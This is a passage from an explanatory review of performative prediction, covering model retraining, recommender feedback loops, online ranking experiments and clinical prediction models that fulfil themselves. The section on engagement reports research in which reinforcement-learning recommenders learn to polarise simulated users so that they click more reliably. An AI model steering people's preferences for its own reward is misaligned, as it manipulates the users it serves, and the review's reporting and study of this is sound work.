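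For small ε, retraining converged within a few rounds. When ε was too large, it failed to converge, and in a version with only two features the models visibly oscillated. Of the values tried, only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. Yet on the same simulator, where γ/β is roughly 0.01, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later found the stable model by retraining until convergence, and they ran experiments at ε = 100. The theorem's limit on ε is very pessimistic for this bank because it has to hold for the worst problem with a given β and γ, and most problems are milder.

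The simulation is good evidence that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary, but it provides little evidence about real borrowers, who don't know the model's weights and wouldn't all respond by the same amount.

### How often to deploy

The theorem assumes that the forecaster sees the whole distribution after each deployment. In practice she sees a limited number of cases, and the first guarantee for finite samples required the number of cases to grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues removed this requirement by studying stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each data point.

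When predictions affect outcomes, adjusting a model is different from deploying it, because people react only to the deployed version. A navigation service could publish a new model after every trip, which the paper calls greedy deployment. With lazy deployment, it would adjust a private copy over many trips before publishing it. Lazy deployment approximates full retraining because the private copy approaches the best fit to the current data.

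Both methods converge to the stable model when ε is below γ/β. Under greedy deployment, the average squared distance to it falls in proportion to 1/k after k deployments, as in ordinary learning. But the strength of convexity that governs the speed drops from γ to γ − εβ, so convergence becomes very slow as ε approaches γ/β. Under lazy deployment, the forecaster can make this distance fall roughly as 1/kᵅ, for any positive α, by collecting about kᵅ data points in round k.

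The table shows what these rates imply for an average squared distance of 0.0001, with all constant factors set to one.

| Schedule | Deployments | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

Lazy deployment uses more data but far fewer deployments. This is often worthwhile because a new model can be expensive to install and everyone subject to it has to adapt. But the constants matter. In experiments that estimated the average of a quantity that shifted with the estimate, greedy deployment did better when the effect was weak and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. Short lazy schedules made faster early progress, while longer ones did better in the end. The credit simulator showed the same pattern, with greedy ahead at ε = 0.001 and lazy well ahead at ε = 100.

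### Memory, and people outside the sample

Retraining takes longer when each distribution also depends on the previous one, as in the models with memory that Brown and colleagues introduced in 2022. If the coin's bias moves only a tenth of the way each round towards the value the current forecast would eventually produce, then with μ = ε = 0.2 retraining still leads to 0.25. But each round removes 8% of the remaining gap to 0.25 instead of 80%, so halving the gap takes about eight rounds. A forecaster who saw such small changes might conclude that her forecasts had almost no effect.

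Memory can also damp an oscillation. If only half the traffic on the R(p) = 1 − p road responds in each round, a forecaster who announces the latest traffic level of 0.8 next sees 0.5. The forecaster can then keep announcing 0.5, because traffic will stay at that level.

A forecaster may also train her model on one group of people and use it on another. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that tests a routing app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. Ordinary statistics limits how much worse the model can do on the wider population, because the test drivers are a random sample of it. But here the test drivers have already reacted to the app, and the others will react after its release.

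Rodemann and colleagues' bounds assume a limit on the size of the reactions but nothing about their direction. The bounds therefore have to cover the worst case, in which the sample fulfils the predictions and the population negates them. For example, the San Francisco drivers might behave as the app predicts, so that its record looks excellent, and drivers elsewhere might then do the opposite. The researchers don't claim to have observed this.

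The resulting guarantee has a term for ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and a term for performativity, which grows with the share of the sample whose data changed in response to the model. A larger sample doesn't remove the performativity term unless that share also falls towards zero. The paper describes this as a trade-off between changing people and learning from them. For example, a job centre that uses training to help more of its clients will have data that are less informative about new clients.

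They illustrate the bound with records from the German Federal Employment Agency. The task is to predict whether someone who has just lost a job will stay unemployed, so that job centres can offer training to those at high risk. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or about 3%, had at least one changed feature 14 days later. With 95% confidence, the loss of a model refitted to the changed data would be at most 0.3 higher on the original population than in training. About 0.01 of that 0.3 comes from sampling error and about 0.29 from performativity. Forecasting 50% for everybody would give a loss of 0.69, so the possible deterioration is large even though few people's features changed.

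However, the records don't include any predictions that job centres acted on. The calculation treats all 1,816 changes as reactions to a model that the researchers fitted themselves. They present the calculation only as an illustration. The 0.3 is an upper limit, and the actual deterioration could be much smaller.

For people outside the sample, Rodemann and colleagues recommend using the model from before any retraining, because the guarantee weakens with each round. This is consistent with the 2020 theorem, in which the forecaster retrains on the same population that she will later judge the model on. A weaker guarantee doesn't prove that the later models are worse. They still consider retraining useful because each round shows how many people respond, which helps to estimate how far the wider population will move.

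### Stable predictors without smooth responses

The convexity assumption excludes neural networks, because their loss usually has many separate low points as a function of their weights. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel studied this case in 2023. The sensitivity assumption excludes hard cut-offs, such as the one that made retraining alternate between 0 and 1. Perdomo's randomised forecasting method, which the first section described as a way to find correct public predictions, doesn't require either assumption.

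His standard for a correct forecast is stricter than matching the average outcome. The forecaster chooses a collection of tests, each a function c of a person's features x and the forecast p. For every test, the average of

c(x, p)(y − p)

must be close to zero. If c is always 1, this says only that forecasts and outcomes agree on average, as in the 1954 papers. If c is 1 for people under 30 with a forecast of 70% and 0 for everybody else, it says that about 70% of that group should have the outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, passing all such tests is equivalent to a condition called outcome indistinguishability. Imagine replacing each real outcome with the toss of a coin weighted by the forecast. No test in the corresponding collection could then tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones.

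Perdomo proves that such a predictor is also stable. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, if the tests include the right functions of some rival models, none of those rivals would do noticeably better on the data the predictor produces. The rivals can include deep neural networks. The main restriction is that forecasts may change only outcomes, not features. A school that gives extra help to pupils with low forecasts meets this condition, but the simulated loan applicants don't.

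In the example that alternated between 0 and 1, a forecaster who announced 0.5 half the time and a number just below it the other half would have a loss of about 0.25, as low as any model's. But the randomised forecast in Perdomo's minimal example, which has the highest loss possible there, also passes every test that varies continuously with the forecast. Perdomo points out that somebody who saw only these data might believe the forecasts had no influence.

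### Searching for the optimum

To find the optimum, a forecaster would like to know the slope of the performative risk, so that she could move downhill. The slope is the sum of two effects, which correspond to learning and steering:

slope of PR = effect of changing the predictions on fixed data + effect of changing the data.

She can estimate the effect on fixed data from the current cases, and retraining stops when that effect is zero. But those cases don't show the effect of changing the data. At the stable coin model of 0.25, the effect on fixed data is 0 and the effect of changing the data is −0.1, so raising θ would reduce the loss.

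Derivative-free methods estimate the slope by trying models on either side of the current one. The forecaster could deploy θ = 0.24 and θ = 0.26, which have performative risks of 0.18856 and 0.18656. The risk falls by 0.002 over a distance of 0.02, so the slope is −0.1. But individual losses vary so much that she would need about 94,000 flips under each model for the difference to be twice its standard error. Using models further apart would take fewer flips but give a cruder estimate. With many parameters, she would also have to try many directions.

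Following the exact slope downhill may still not lead to the optimum, because the performative risk can curve downwards even when the retraining theorem's conditions all hold. This happens with the coin when ε is between 0.5 and 1. Retraining then converges to the stable model, while moving downhill leads to one end of the permitted range or the other. When μ isn't zero, only one end is optimal.

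### Ruling out models without deploying them

Bandit methods search the whole range of models instead of following a slope. They are named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide her plays between trying new machines and using the best one so far. A forecaster faces the same choice each time she deploys a model. Her regret is how much more total loss she incurs than if she had deployed the optimal model every time.

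Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, noticed that a forecaster learns more than the gambler does. After deploying φ, she sees the data it produced, and can calculate how any other model θ would do on them. The only unknown is how far the data would shift if she deployed θ, and sensitivity limits that. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit that a data point moves, then

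Risk(θ, D(φ)) − Lε‖θ − φ‖ ≤ PR(θ) ≤ Risk(θ, D(φ)) + Lε‖θ − φ‖.

If the lower limit for some model is above the upper limit for another, the forecaster can discard it without ever deploying it.

For the coin with μ = ε = 0.2, L is 1 and θ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the forecaster deploys θ = 0.25 and collects enough flips to measure the chances precisely. The model θ = −0.25 would have a loss of 0.4375 on those flips. Deploying it would shift the chances, but this could lower its loss by at most 0.1, so its performative risk is at least 0.3375, compared with 0.1875 for the model in use. The same calculation excludes every model outside the range from 0.05 to 0.45. If she then deploys 0.35, she measures a risk of 0.1835, and only models between about 0.07 and 0.23 or between 0.27 and 0.39 remain. This excludes the stable model, 0.25, but keeps the optimum, 0.333.

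The full algorithm works in phases. It spreads trial models across the remaining range, deploys each one for long enough to estimate its data to a set precision, and discards what it can. The next phase uses a finer spacing and twice the precision. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this finds a nearly optimal model without any assumption of convexity, whereas earlier methods for finding the optimum had to prove or assume that the performative risk was convex. Over T deployments, leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than

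√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) (Lε)^(d/(d+2)).

The value of d is at most the number of parameters, and is smaller when few models are close to optimal. When ε is zero, only the √T term remains, which reflects sampling error. Even then, an ordinary bandit method would have to try models across the whole range, because it uses only the loss of each deployed model and ignores the rest of the data.

With performative effects, the guaranteed improvement can be very slow. When d is 10, halving the average regret could take about 4,000 times as many deployments. Knowing more about how the data respond can greatly reduce that number. If the data shift in proportion to the parameters, as the features of the simulated loan applicants do, the forecaster can estimate the shift by regression, and halving the average regret takes about four times as many deployments.

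All these searches explore by deploying models on people to see how they react. To learn how a different model would affect defaults, a bank has to use it to set some people's interest rates. The algorithm may even deploy a model already found to be inferior, because the data would help evaluate similar models. Regret measures only the bank's loss, so a borrower who defaults because of an experimental interest rate adds nothing to regret if the model predicted the default.

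The forecaster must also supply a value for ε before she begins. If she believed the coin's ε was at most 0.05, then after deploying 0.25 she would discard everything outside 0.2 to 0.3, including the optimum. Assuming a larger ε would prevent this mistake, but she would then have to try more models on more people.

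## How do recommender systems shape the tastes they learn from?

Few models are retrained as often as recommender systems. A video platform predicts which clips a visitor would click on, shows her the most likely ones, and trains its next model on her clicks. Those clicks depend partly on what she likes and partly on what the previous model showed her. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) uses the term "algorithmic confounding" for what happens when a platform models behaviour without accounting for its own recommendations.

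The loop can preserve a mistake indefinitely. Suppose a platform has room to display one clip. Visitors would click on clip A 10% of the time and on clip B 12% of the time. The platform's estimate for A is correct, but a run of bad luck has left it with an estimate of 9% for B, so it displays A. After 1,000 displays it has about 100 clicks, which confirms the estimate for A. It gets no new data on B, so the 9% is never corrected. The model is performatively stable, because refitting it on the new data changes nothing, but it is not optimal, because the platform would get about 20 more clicks per thousand displays by showing B.

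### Three explanations for the same clicks

Suppose the platform starts recommending cooking videos to a visitor, and a month later she is clicking on more of them and rating them higher. She may be clicking on more cooking videos because she sees more of them. Her ratings may be higher because the platform displays "you'll love this: 4.5 stars" and the number pulls her own rating upwards. Or her taste may have changed, so that she enjoys cooking videos more than she used to and would look for them elsewhere.

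If the recommendations have changed only what she sees, she should click on cooking videos about as often each time they are shown as she did before, provided they appear in the same positions. If the score has influenced her judgement, that effect should disappear when the platform hides the score. If her taste has changed, the change should last after the recommendations stop. An ordinary log of clicks and ratings is not enough to test any of these predictions.

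In their review of the field, *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) report a similar classification by Pagan and colleagues. "Model" feedback occurs when earlier predictions determine which data a firm collects, as when a lender has repayment records only for the loans it approved. "Individual" feedback occurs when decisions change the person. Both kinds can occur in the same system, and they need different remedies. Showing clip B a few hundred times would correct the platform's estimate, but it wouldn't restore a taste that the recommendations had already changed.

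### Narrower choices with fixed tastes

Chaney and colleagues simulated what exposure can do by itself. Their 100 simulated users had fixed tastes, so no recommendation could change what anybody liked. Ten new items arrived each round, and each user chose one item that she hadn't chosen before. She picked the item with the highest value of

n^(−0.8) × P,

where n is the item's position in her list and P is the part of its value that she can judge in advance. To beat the item at the top of the list, an item in second place has to look 1.74 times as good, and an item in tenth place 6.3 times as good.

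The simulation compared four common ways of ranking items: by overall popularity, by how well their attributes match the user (content filtering), by what the user's friends chose (social filtering), and by matrix factorization, which infers hidden preferences from everyone's past choices. The benchmarks were random lists and ideal lists that ranked items by each user's true preferences. In one version, the system trained once after 50 rounds and then ran for another 50. In the other, it retrained in each of the last 90 rounds on all the data so far.

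To measure how alike people's choices became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user the system considered most similar. They calculated each pair's overlap by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two users have each chosen 50 items and share 25 of them, the overlap is 25/75, or one third. They compared this with the overlap the same two people would have had under ideal recommendations.

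After a single round of training, users' choices overlapped slightly more than was ideal, but the excess soon faded. With repeated retraining, overlap rose above the ideal level under every method except random lists, and it kept rising without making users better off. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had converged most. When the researchers paired users at random instead, popularity rankings had the strongest effect and content filtering the weakest.

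The discount for position causes these results. On average, the simulated users can judge 98% of an item's value for themselves, and if position made no difference, each of them would choose the same items whatever the system recommended. The findings held for other versions of the discount, and real people do click more on items near the top of a list. But real viewers know much less than the simulated users about a film they haven't seen, so a good recommender can help them more.

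Confounded data also distort tests of new recommenders, because a test on clicks collected under an old system favours systems that resemble it. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a film recommendation site whose public data sets many researchers use. It uses collaborative filtering, which relies on the past choices of similar users, so tests on its data probably favour other systems that do the same. In a preliminary test, weighting records differently reduced the excess similarity and made users better off. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool for studying recommenders, later rebuilt the model with both its single and repeated training, so other researchers can vary the assumptions.

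### When interest drifts to an extreme

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, and she clicks on the item with probability

φ = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)).

An interest of zero gives a 50% chance of a click. After each display, her interest rises by δ if she clicks and falls by δ if she doesn't, so the expected change is

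δ(2φ − 1).

If δ is positive, interest tends to rise when μ is above zero and fall when μ is below zero. A user who starts at μ = 1 has a 73% chance of clicking. If δ = 0.01, about 280 displays would raise that chance to 95%, leaving random variation aside. The same number of displays would lower the chance from 27% to 5% for a user who started at μ = −1.

Jiang and colleagues define two kinds of "degeneracy". Interest is strongly degenerate if its distance from where it started grows without limit and it stays away. It is weakly degenerate if that distance exceeds every limit at some time, even if interest keeps coming back. They prove weak degeneracy under the mild condition that interest always has some chance of rising when above a certain level and some chance of falling when below it. To prove strong degeneracy, they also assume that the steps are bounded and that the average drift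 points outwards by at least some fixed amount once interest is far from the middle.

The mild condition covers people whom almost nobody would describe as drifting to an extreme. Suppose δ is −0.01, so that each click slightly lowers the user's interest in the item and each refusal slightly raises it. Her interest then tends to return to zero. It still counts as weakly degenerate, because random variation will eventually carry it past any level, but getting from 0 to 2 would take an astronomical number of displays. The simulation drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half its items had a negative δ and behaved this way. Jiang and colleagues apply the strong degeneracy theorem to all the items, but its drift condition fails for those with negative δ.

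The simulated platform displayed five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. A system given the user's exact current interests, which displayed her top five items, changed those interests faster than two algorithms that had to learn them by trial and error. Random recommendations changed them most slowly, so greater accuracy sped up the drift. Adding a little random noise to the perfectly informed system also sped it up, because the noise led the system to display items whose appeal grew fastest, but larger amounts of noise slowed the drift again. A steady supply of new items stopped the drift under random recommendations and under both learning algorithms. It only slowed the drift under the perfectly informed system, because that system kept displaying old favourites.

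Once interest is high, further growth "without limit" has little effect on clicks, since raising μ from 5 to 50 only raises the chance of a click from 99.3% to nearly 100%. The more important question is whether a click makes a real person more or less interested, which neither the theorems nor the simulation can show. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interests are hidden, so anyone studying real users would need a good proxy for them.

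A 2014 analysis of MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues found that the range of films recommended to users and the range they engaged with both narrowed over time. This would happen if users with fixed tastes chose from ranked lists, or if recommendations based on users' tastes reinforced those tastes.

### Turning the charts upside down

Experiments can separate these explanations by changing what people see while keeping the items the same. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, let 14,341 participants download songs they didn't know, with or without information about earlier participants' choices. Those who could see download counts entered one of eight "worlds", each with its own counts. Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict.

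Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, then tested the effect of false information in a similar market with 12,207 participants. They inverted the songs' popularity, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded, and so on, and added later participants' downloads to these false counts. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the best songs eventually recovered, so the inverted ranking was only partly self-fulfilling. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

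Exposure seems to explain much of what happens in online cultural markets. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed data from about 14,000 users and split each download into two steps, listening to a song and then deciding whether to keep it. Download counts and position affected which songs people tried, but the counts made no material difference to whether people downloaded a song after listening to it. This would help explain why good songs can recover from low exposure, since people who try them judge them on their merits.

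*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a false popularity ranking could correct itself. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number resist and choose what is best. Their choices make the better option more popular, which gives later people a reason to choose it too, until it takes the lead. If too few people resist, the false ranking persists. A recommender that shows only its top items makes resistance harder, because people don't see better items that are ranked lower.

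Other experiments did change people's judgement. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes one in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave more than 100,000 new comments on a Reddit-like site a false upvote, a false downvote or neither. A false upvote was self-fulfilling because it made further upvotes more likely. A false downvote made further downvotes more likely but also attracted extra upvotes, so its net effect was close to zero. Comments with either kind of false vote also drew more votes in total, so attention accounts for part of the result.

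### Predicted ratings that pull real ones

The music market showed users other people's choices, but many recommenders show a prediction about the individual user, such as how many stars she will give a film. *Is seeing believing?*, a 2003 paper by Cosley, Lam and colleagues, studied whether these predictions affect users' opinions. According to the next paper discussed here, people who re-rated films without seeing a prediction gave much the same ratings as before. When the site showed a prediction one point above or below a person's original rating, her new rating tended to move toward it.

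Those users were remembering films they had already seen. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested people who were watching or reading something for the first time in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, a 2011 workshop paper. In the first of three experiments, about 200 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Those who saw no prediction gave it an average of 3.22. Those told that the system predicted they would give it 4.5 averaged 3.48, and those told 1.5 averaged 2.78.

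The prediction seems to have influenced how people rated the episode rather than how they experienced it. People who saw the prediction only after the episode still gave average ratings of 3.43 when it was high and 2.88 when it was low. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the study could have missed a modest effect of timing. Credibility also mattered. When the researchers described the system as an early version giving tentative predictions, the averages were 3.08 and 2.83, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The response to Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster likewise depended on how much people believed her announcement.

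The second experiment used a working recommender and raised or lowered its actual predictions by 1.5 points. The third did the same with jokes, showing each of 61 people changes of several sizes. In that experiment, each point added to the displayed prediction raised the rating by 0.35 points on average. The other two imply smaller effects, of about 0.23 and 0.17 per point. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), the journal version, describes the effect as continuous and linear.

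This could make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a reader would rate a joke q if she saw no score, and a displayed score s pulls her 35% of the way towards it. Her rating is then

0.65q + 0.35s,

which differs from the displayed score by 0.65(q − s). The site would measure an error 35% smaller than the true one.

The data don't support an improvement that large. In the joke experiment, the gap between the rating and the genuine prediction had a standard deviation of 0.97 when people saw the prediction and 1.07 when they saw no score, a reduction of about 9%. The television experiment found no reduction. False scores clearly moved people's ratings, but these experiments give only weak evidence that showing people a genuine prediction makes it look much more accurate.

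Retraining could also remove the bias. If a joke deserves a 3 and the site displays 4.5, the formula gives an average rating of about 3.5. If the site then displays that average to a second group of readers, they will give about 3.2, and a third group shown 3.2 will give about 3.1. The bias lasts longer if the site keeps averaging in the old ratings, or if each item gets rated only once. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, later tested different ways of displaying the prediction. Graphical displays caused less bias than numbers did, but no display removed it.

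In 2014 Christian Rudder, a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid, described in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* how the company had shown some pairs of users false compatibility scores. The test measured the chance that a first message would lead to a conversation of at least four messages, instead of using a rating.

| | Site displays a 30% match | Site displays a 90% match |
|---|---|---|
| True score 30% | 10% | 17% |
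| True score 90% | 16% | 20% |

If the site had displayed only true scores, its log would have contained only two of these four figures, 10% for poor matches and 20% for good ones, and the score would have seemed to predict a difference of ten percentage points. But among pairs shown the same score, a true score of 90% rather than 30% raised the chance by only six points or three, depending on which score they saw. Among pairs with the same true score, displaying 90% rather than 30% raised it by seven points or four. Telling two people they were compatible therefore had about as much effect as their measured compatibility.

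These figures come from a company blog post and cover only pairs where someone sent a first message. People who write to someone shown as a 30% match may be unusually keen, which could hide part of the display's effect. Four messages are also weak evidence of a relationship.

### Engagement as a long-run target

The systems described so far predicted a user's next choice or rating, and changed the user only as a side effect. A system that maximises engagement over months can do better by making a user easier to please, which is a form of steering. In theory, a system that maximises only the next click gains nothing from this, though its training can still reward steering.

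Suppose a news feed can show a reader balanced articles, which she opens 50% of the time, or partisan ones, which she opens 30% of the time at first. Seeing ten partisan articles would change her enough that she opened 80% of later partisan articles. A system that considers only the next click shows balanced articles, which would get 50 clicks over 100 articles. Showing only partisan articles would get 75 clicks, with 3 from the first ten articles and 72 from the other 90. Any system that plans at least 17 articles ahead would get more clicks by showing partisan articles.

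Reinforcement learning trains a system to find this kind of plan by maximising its total reward over a sequence of actions. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) trained Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to recommend political content to simulated users. It consistently learned to polarise them with its early recommendations, because they then responded more reliably to content that matched their new views. The researchers also used causal diagrams to argue that existing proposals for reinforcement-learning recommenders didn't adequately prevent this.

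In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggested estimating how a recommender would change users' preferences before deploying it. They trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how preferences would develop under an untried recommender. The designer then chooses a range of "safe shifts", for example those close to how preferences would develop without the system's interference, and penalises the recommender for causing shifts outside that range. In their simulations, this avoided manipulative recommendations and still produced engagement.

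In both papers, the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. Evans and Kasirzadeh show that an algorithm can find and exploit a weakness of this kind without being programmed to, but their simulation doesn't show how easily real readers can be manipulated. Choosing the safe range is also a value judgement, because people's tastes can change for good reasons too. Somebody who comes to love opera after a few good recommendations might well be grateful for them.

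### What happens on real platforms

For some years, critics argued that YouTube's recommendations led viewers towards extreme political videos. Researchers can't test this with viewing records alone, because people who like such videos both look for them and have them recommended. In *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of viewers' own preferences. Some bots reproduced the viewing of real people, while others began with the same history and then followed the recommendations by a fixed rule.

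On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the bots that copied real users, and the difference was greatest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, while those on the home page took longer. These results apply to YouTube after its 2019 algorithm change and provide little evidence about the earlier version. Because bots have no tastes, the experiment measured only exposure and could not test whether recommendations change what people like.

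In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a video site they built to resemble YouTube. They altered YouTube's actual recommendations to make them more balanced or more slanted, which had limited effects on people's views about policy. The experiments involved about 130,000 altered recommendations, or roughly 15 per person. The results are decent evidence against rapid changes in opinion, but they can't rule out slow drift of the kind Jiang and colleagues modelled, where a large change took hundreds of displays.

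Longer experiments have found some effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, randomly assigned users of the social network X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, and their political opinions became more conservative on several issues. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. The researchers trace this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after switching the algorithm off.

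A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months and found no significant change in political attitudes. But if recommendations have lasting effects on a person's list of contacts, turning them off won't show the effect of first turning them on. On X, the algorithm first changed what people saw, but the effect persisted without the algorithm, as a change in taste would.

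Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. A browser extension then moved such posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. Seeing fewer of them made people feel warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them feel colder, by about two points on a 100-point scale. The change was small, but it took only ten days and didn't require the platform's cooperation. The language model only sorted posts that people had written. It didn't make predictions about the readers or learn from their responses, so the experiment measured how ranking affects readers but not how their responses change later rankings.

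### Measuring the power to steer

The same change of ranking can have a large effect on one platform and almost none on another, depending on what people can do instead. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner's performative power puts a number on this. Let z(u) be the data that person u produces now, and z_f(u) the data she would produce if the firm took some other action f, such as using a different ranking. Performative power is

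P = the largest value, over the actions f available to the firm, of the average over all people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

The distance can be any measure that suits the case, such as the number of clicks that move from one website to another. If a firm's most disruptive ranking would change one click in five for the average user, its performative power over clicks is 0.2.

This limits how much a firm can gain from steering. Suppose its loss changes by at most L for each unit the data move. Deploying a model then changes that model's expected loss by at most LP from its value on the current data. The loss of the best model for the current data can rise by at most LP on deployment, and the loss of the performatively optimal model can fall by at most LP, so their losses after deployment differ by at most 2LP. A firm with little performative power (a small P) can therefore do almost as well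 by learning from the current data without trying to steer.

Calculating P exactly would require trying every action on everybody, but measuring how far one action moves people gives a lower bound. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An Engine Not a Camera*, used this to study online search from outside the search company. They wrote a browser extension that volunteers installed. For randomly chosen searches, it rearranged the results before they appeared, for example by swapping the first two, and recorded which one the user clicked. This imitates a change to the search engine's ranking, and the randomization separates the effect of a result's position from the effect of its quality.

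Over tens of thousands of clicks, moving the first result down one place reduced the clicks it received by roughly two-fifths. The researchers relate this to the European Commission's case against Google for favouring its own shopping service, where the effect of position on traffic was a central issue. The volunteers chose to install the extension, so they may not have been typical users. The experiment also measured only power over single clicks, when the same page was still available one line further down. A search engine with this much power over clicks might have far less power over what people want to read next year. Testing that would require a different measure of how much people change and a much longer experiment.

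## What happens when hospitals, schools and police act on predictions?

Unlike a viewer who can ignore a recommended video, a patient in a coma has no say in how her doctors act on a prediction about her. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes the danger that doctors predict she will do badly, withdraw life support because of that prediction, and she dies. The prediction then counts as correct, even if she would have recovered with treatment.

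Acting on a prediction can also hide the prediction's benefit. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. If a high score prompts a follow-up visit that keeps a patient out of hospital, the prediction counts as a false alarm. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, conclude that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts are, the faster the model will appear to get worse.

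*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes both problems in intensive care. Its first example concerns ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and risky, so a hospital might refuse it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Suppose a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO and they die, and when the hospital refits the model to the new records, it predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

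In the paper's second example, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will suffer a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give her fluids and a steroid, and her blood pressure holds. Someone who later compares predictions with outcomes will think the model overestimates the risk. Both examples are hypothetical, and the paper doesn't estimate how often either happens.

### A harmful model that passes its tests

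*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when a model can harm patients and still appear to perform well once in use. In the setting it studies, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. A new model uses one yes-or-no feature that the old policy ignored, and doctors now treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold.

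Researchers usually judge such models by discrimination, or how well they separate patients who will have the outcome from those who won't. The standard measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before. Their definition is based on the model's measured performance, unlike the definition by comparison used so far.

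Their main example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital reserves it for the patients a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts shorter survival for them and they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withdraws radiotherapy from the patients it was helping and continues giving it to the others.

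As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the first group, 70 of whom survive for six months either way, but it raises the number of survivors in the second group from 30 to 50. A model fitted when everybody was treated predicts survival rates of 70% and 50%. If doctors then treat only patients with a predicted survival rate above 60%, the fast-growing group goes untreated, and 20 more people die within six months than if everybody were treated.

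Van Amsterdam and colleagues show in their appendix that when a model has only two possible scores, its AUC is the average of two shares. In this example, they are the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of patients who died who had the lower one. Before deployment, 70 of the 120 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 50 of the 80 patients who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUC is (0.583 + 0.625)/2, or about 0.60. After deployment, both shares are 70 out of 100, so the AUC is 0.70, which means the model separates survivors from those who die better than before.

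The opposite can happen with a preventive drug. Suppose that without it, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks, and that treating the high-risk group reduces the 40 to 15. The treatment prevents 25 heart attacks but lowers the AUC.

| Outcome predicted | Who gets treatment | Rate in group with higher score | Rate in group with lower score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
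| Survival | Everybody | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Survival | Higher score only | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Heart attack | Nobody | 40% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Heart attack | Higher score only | 15% | 10% | 0.56 |

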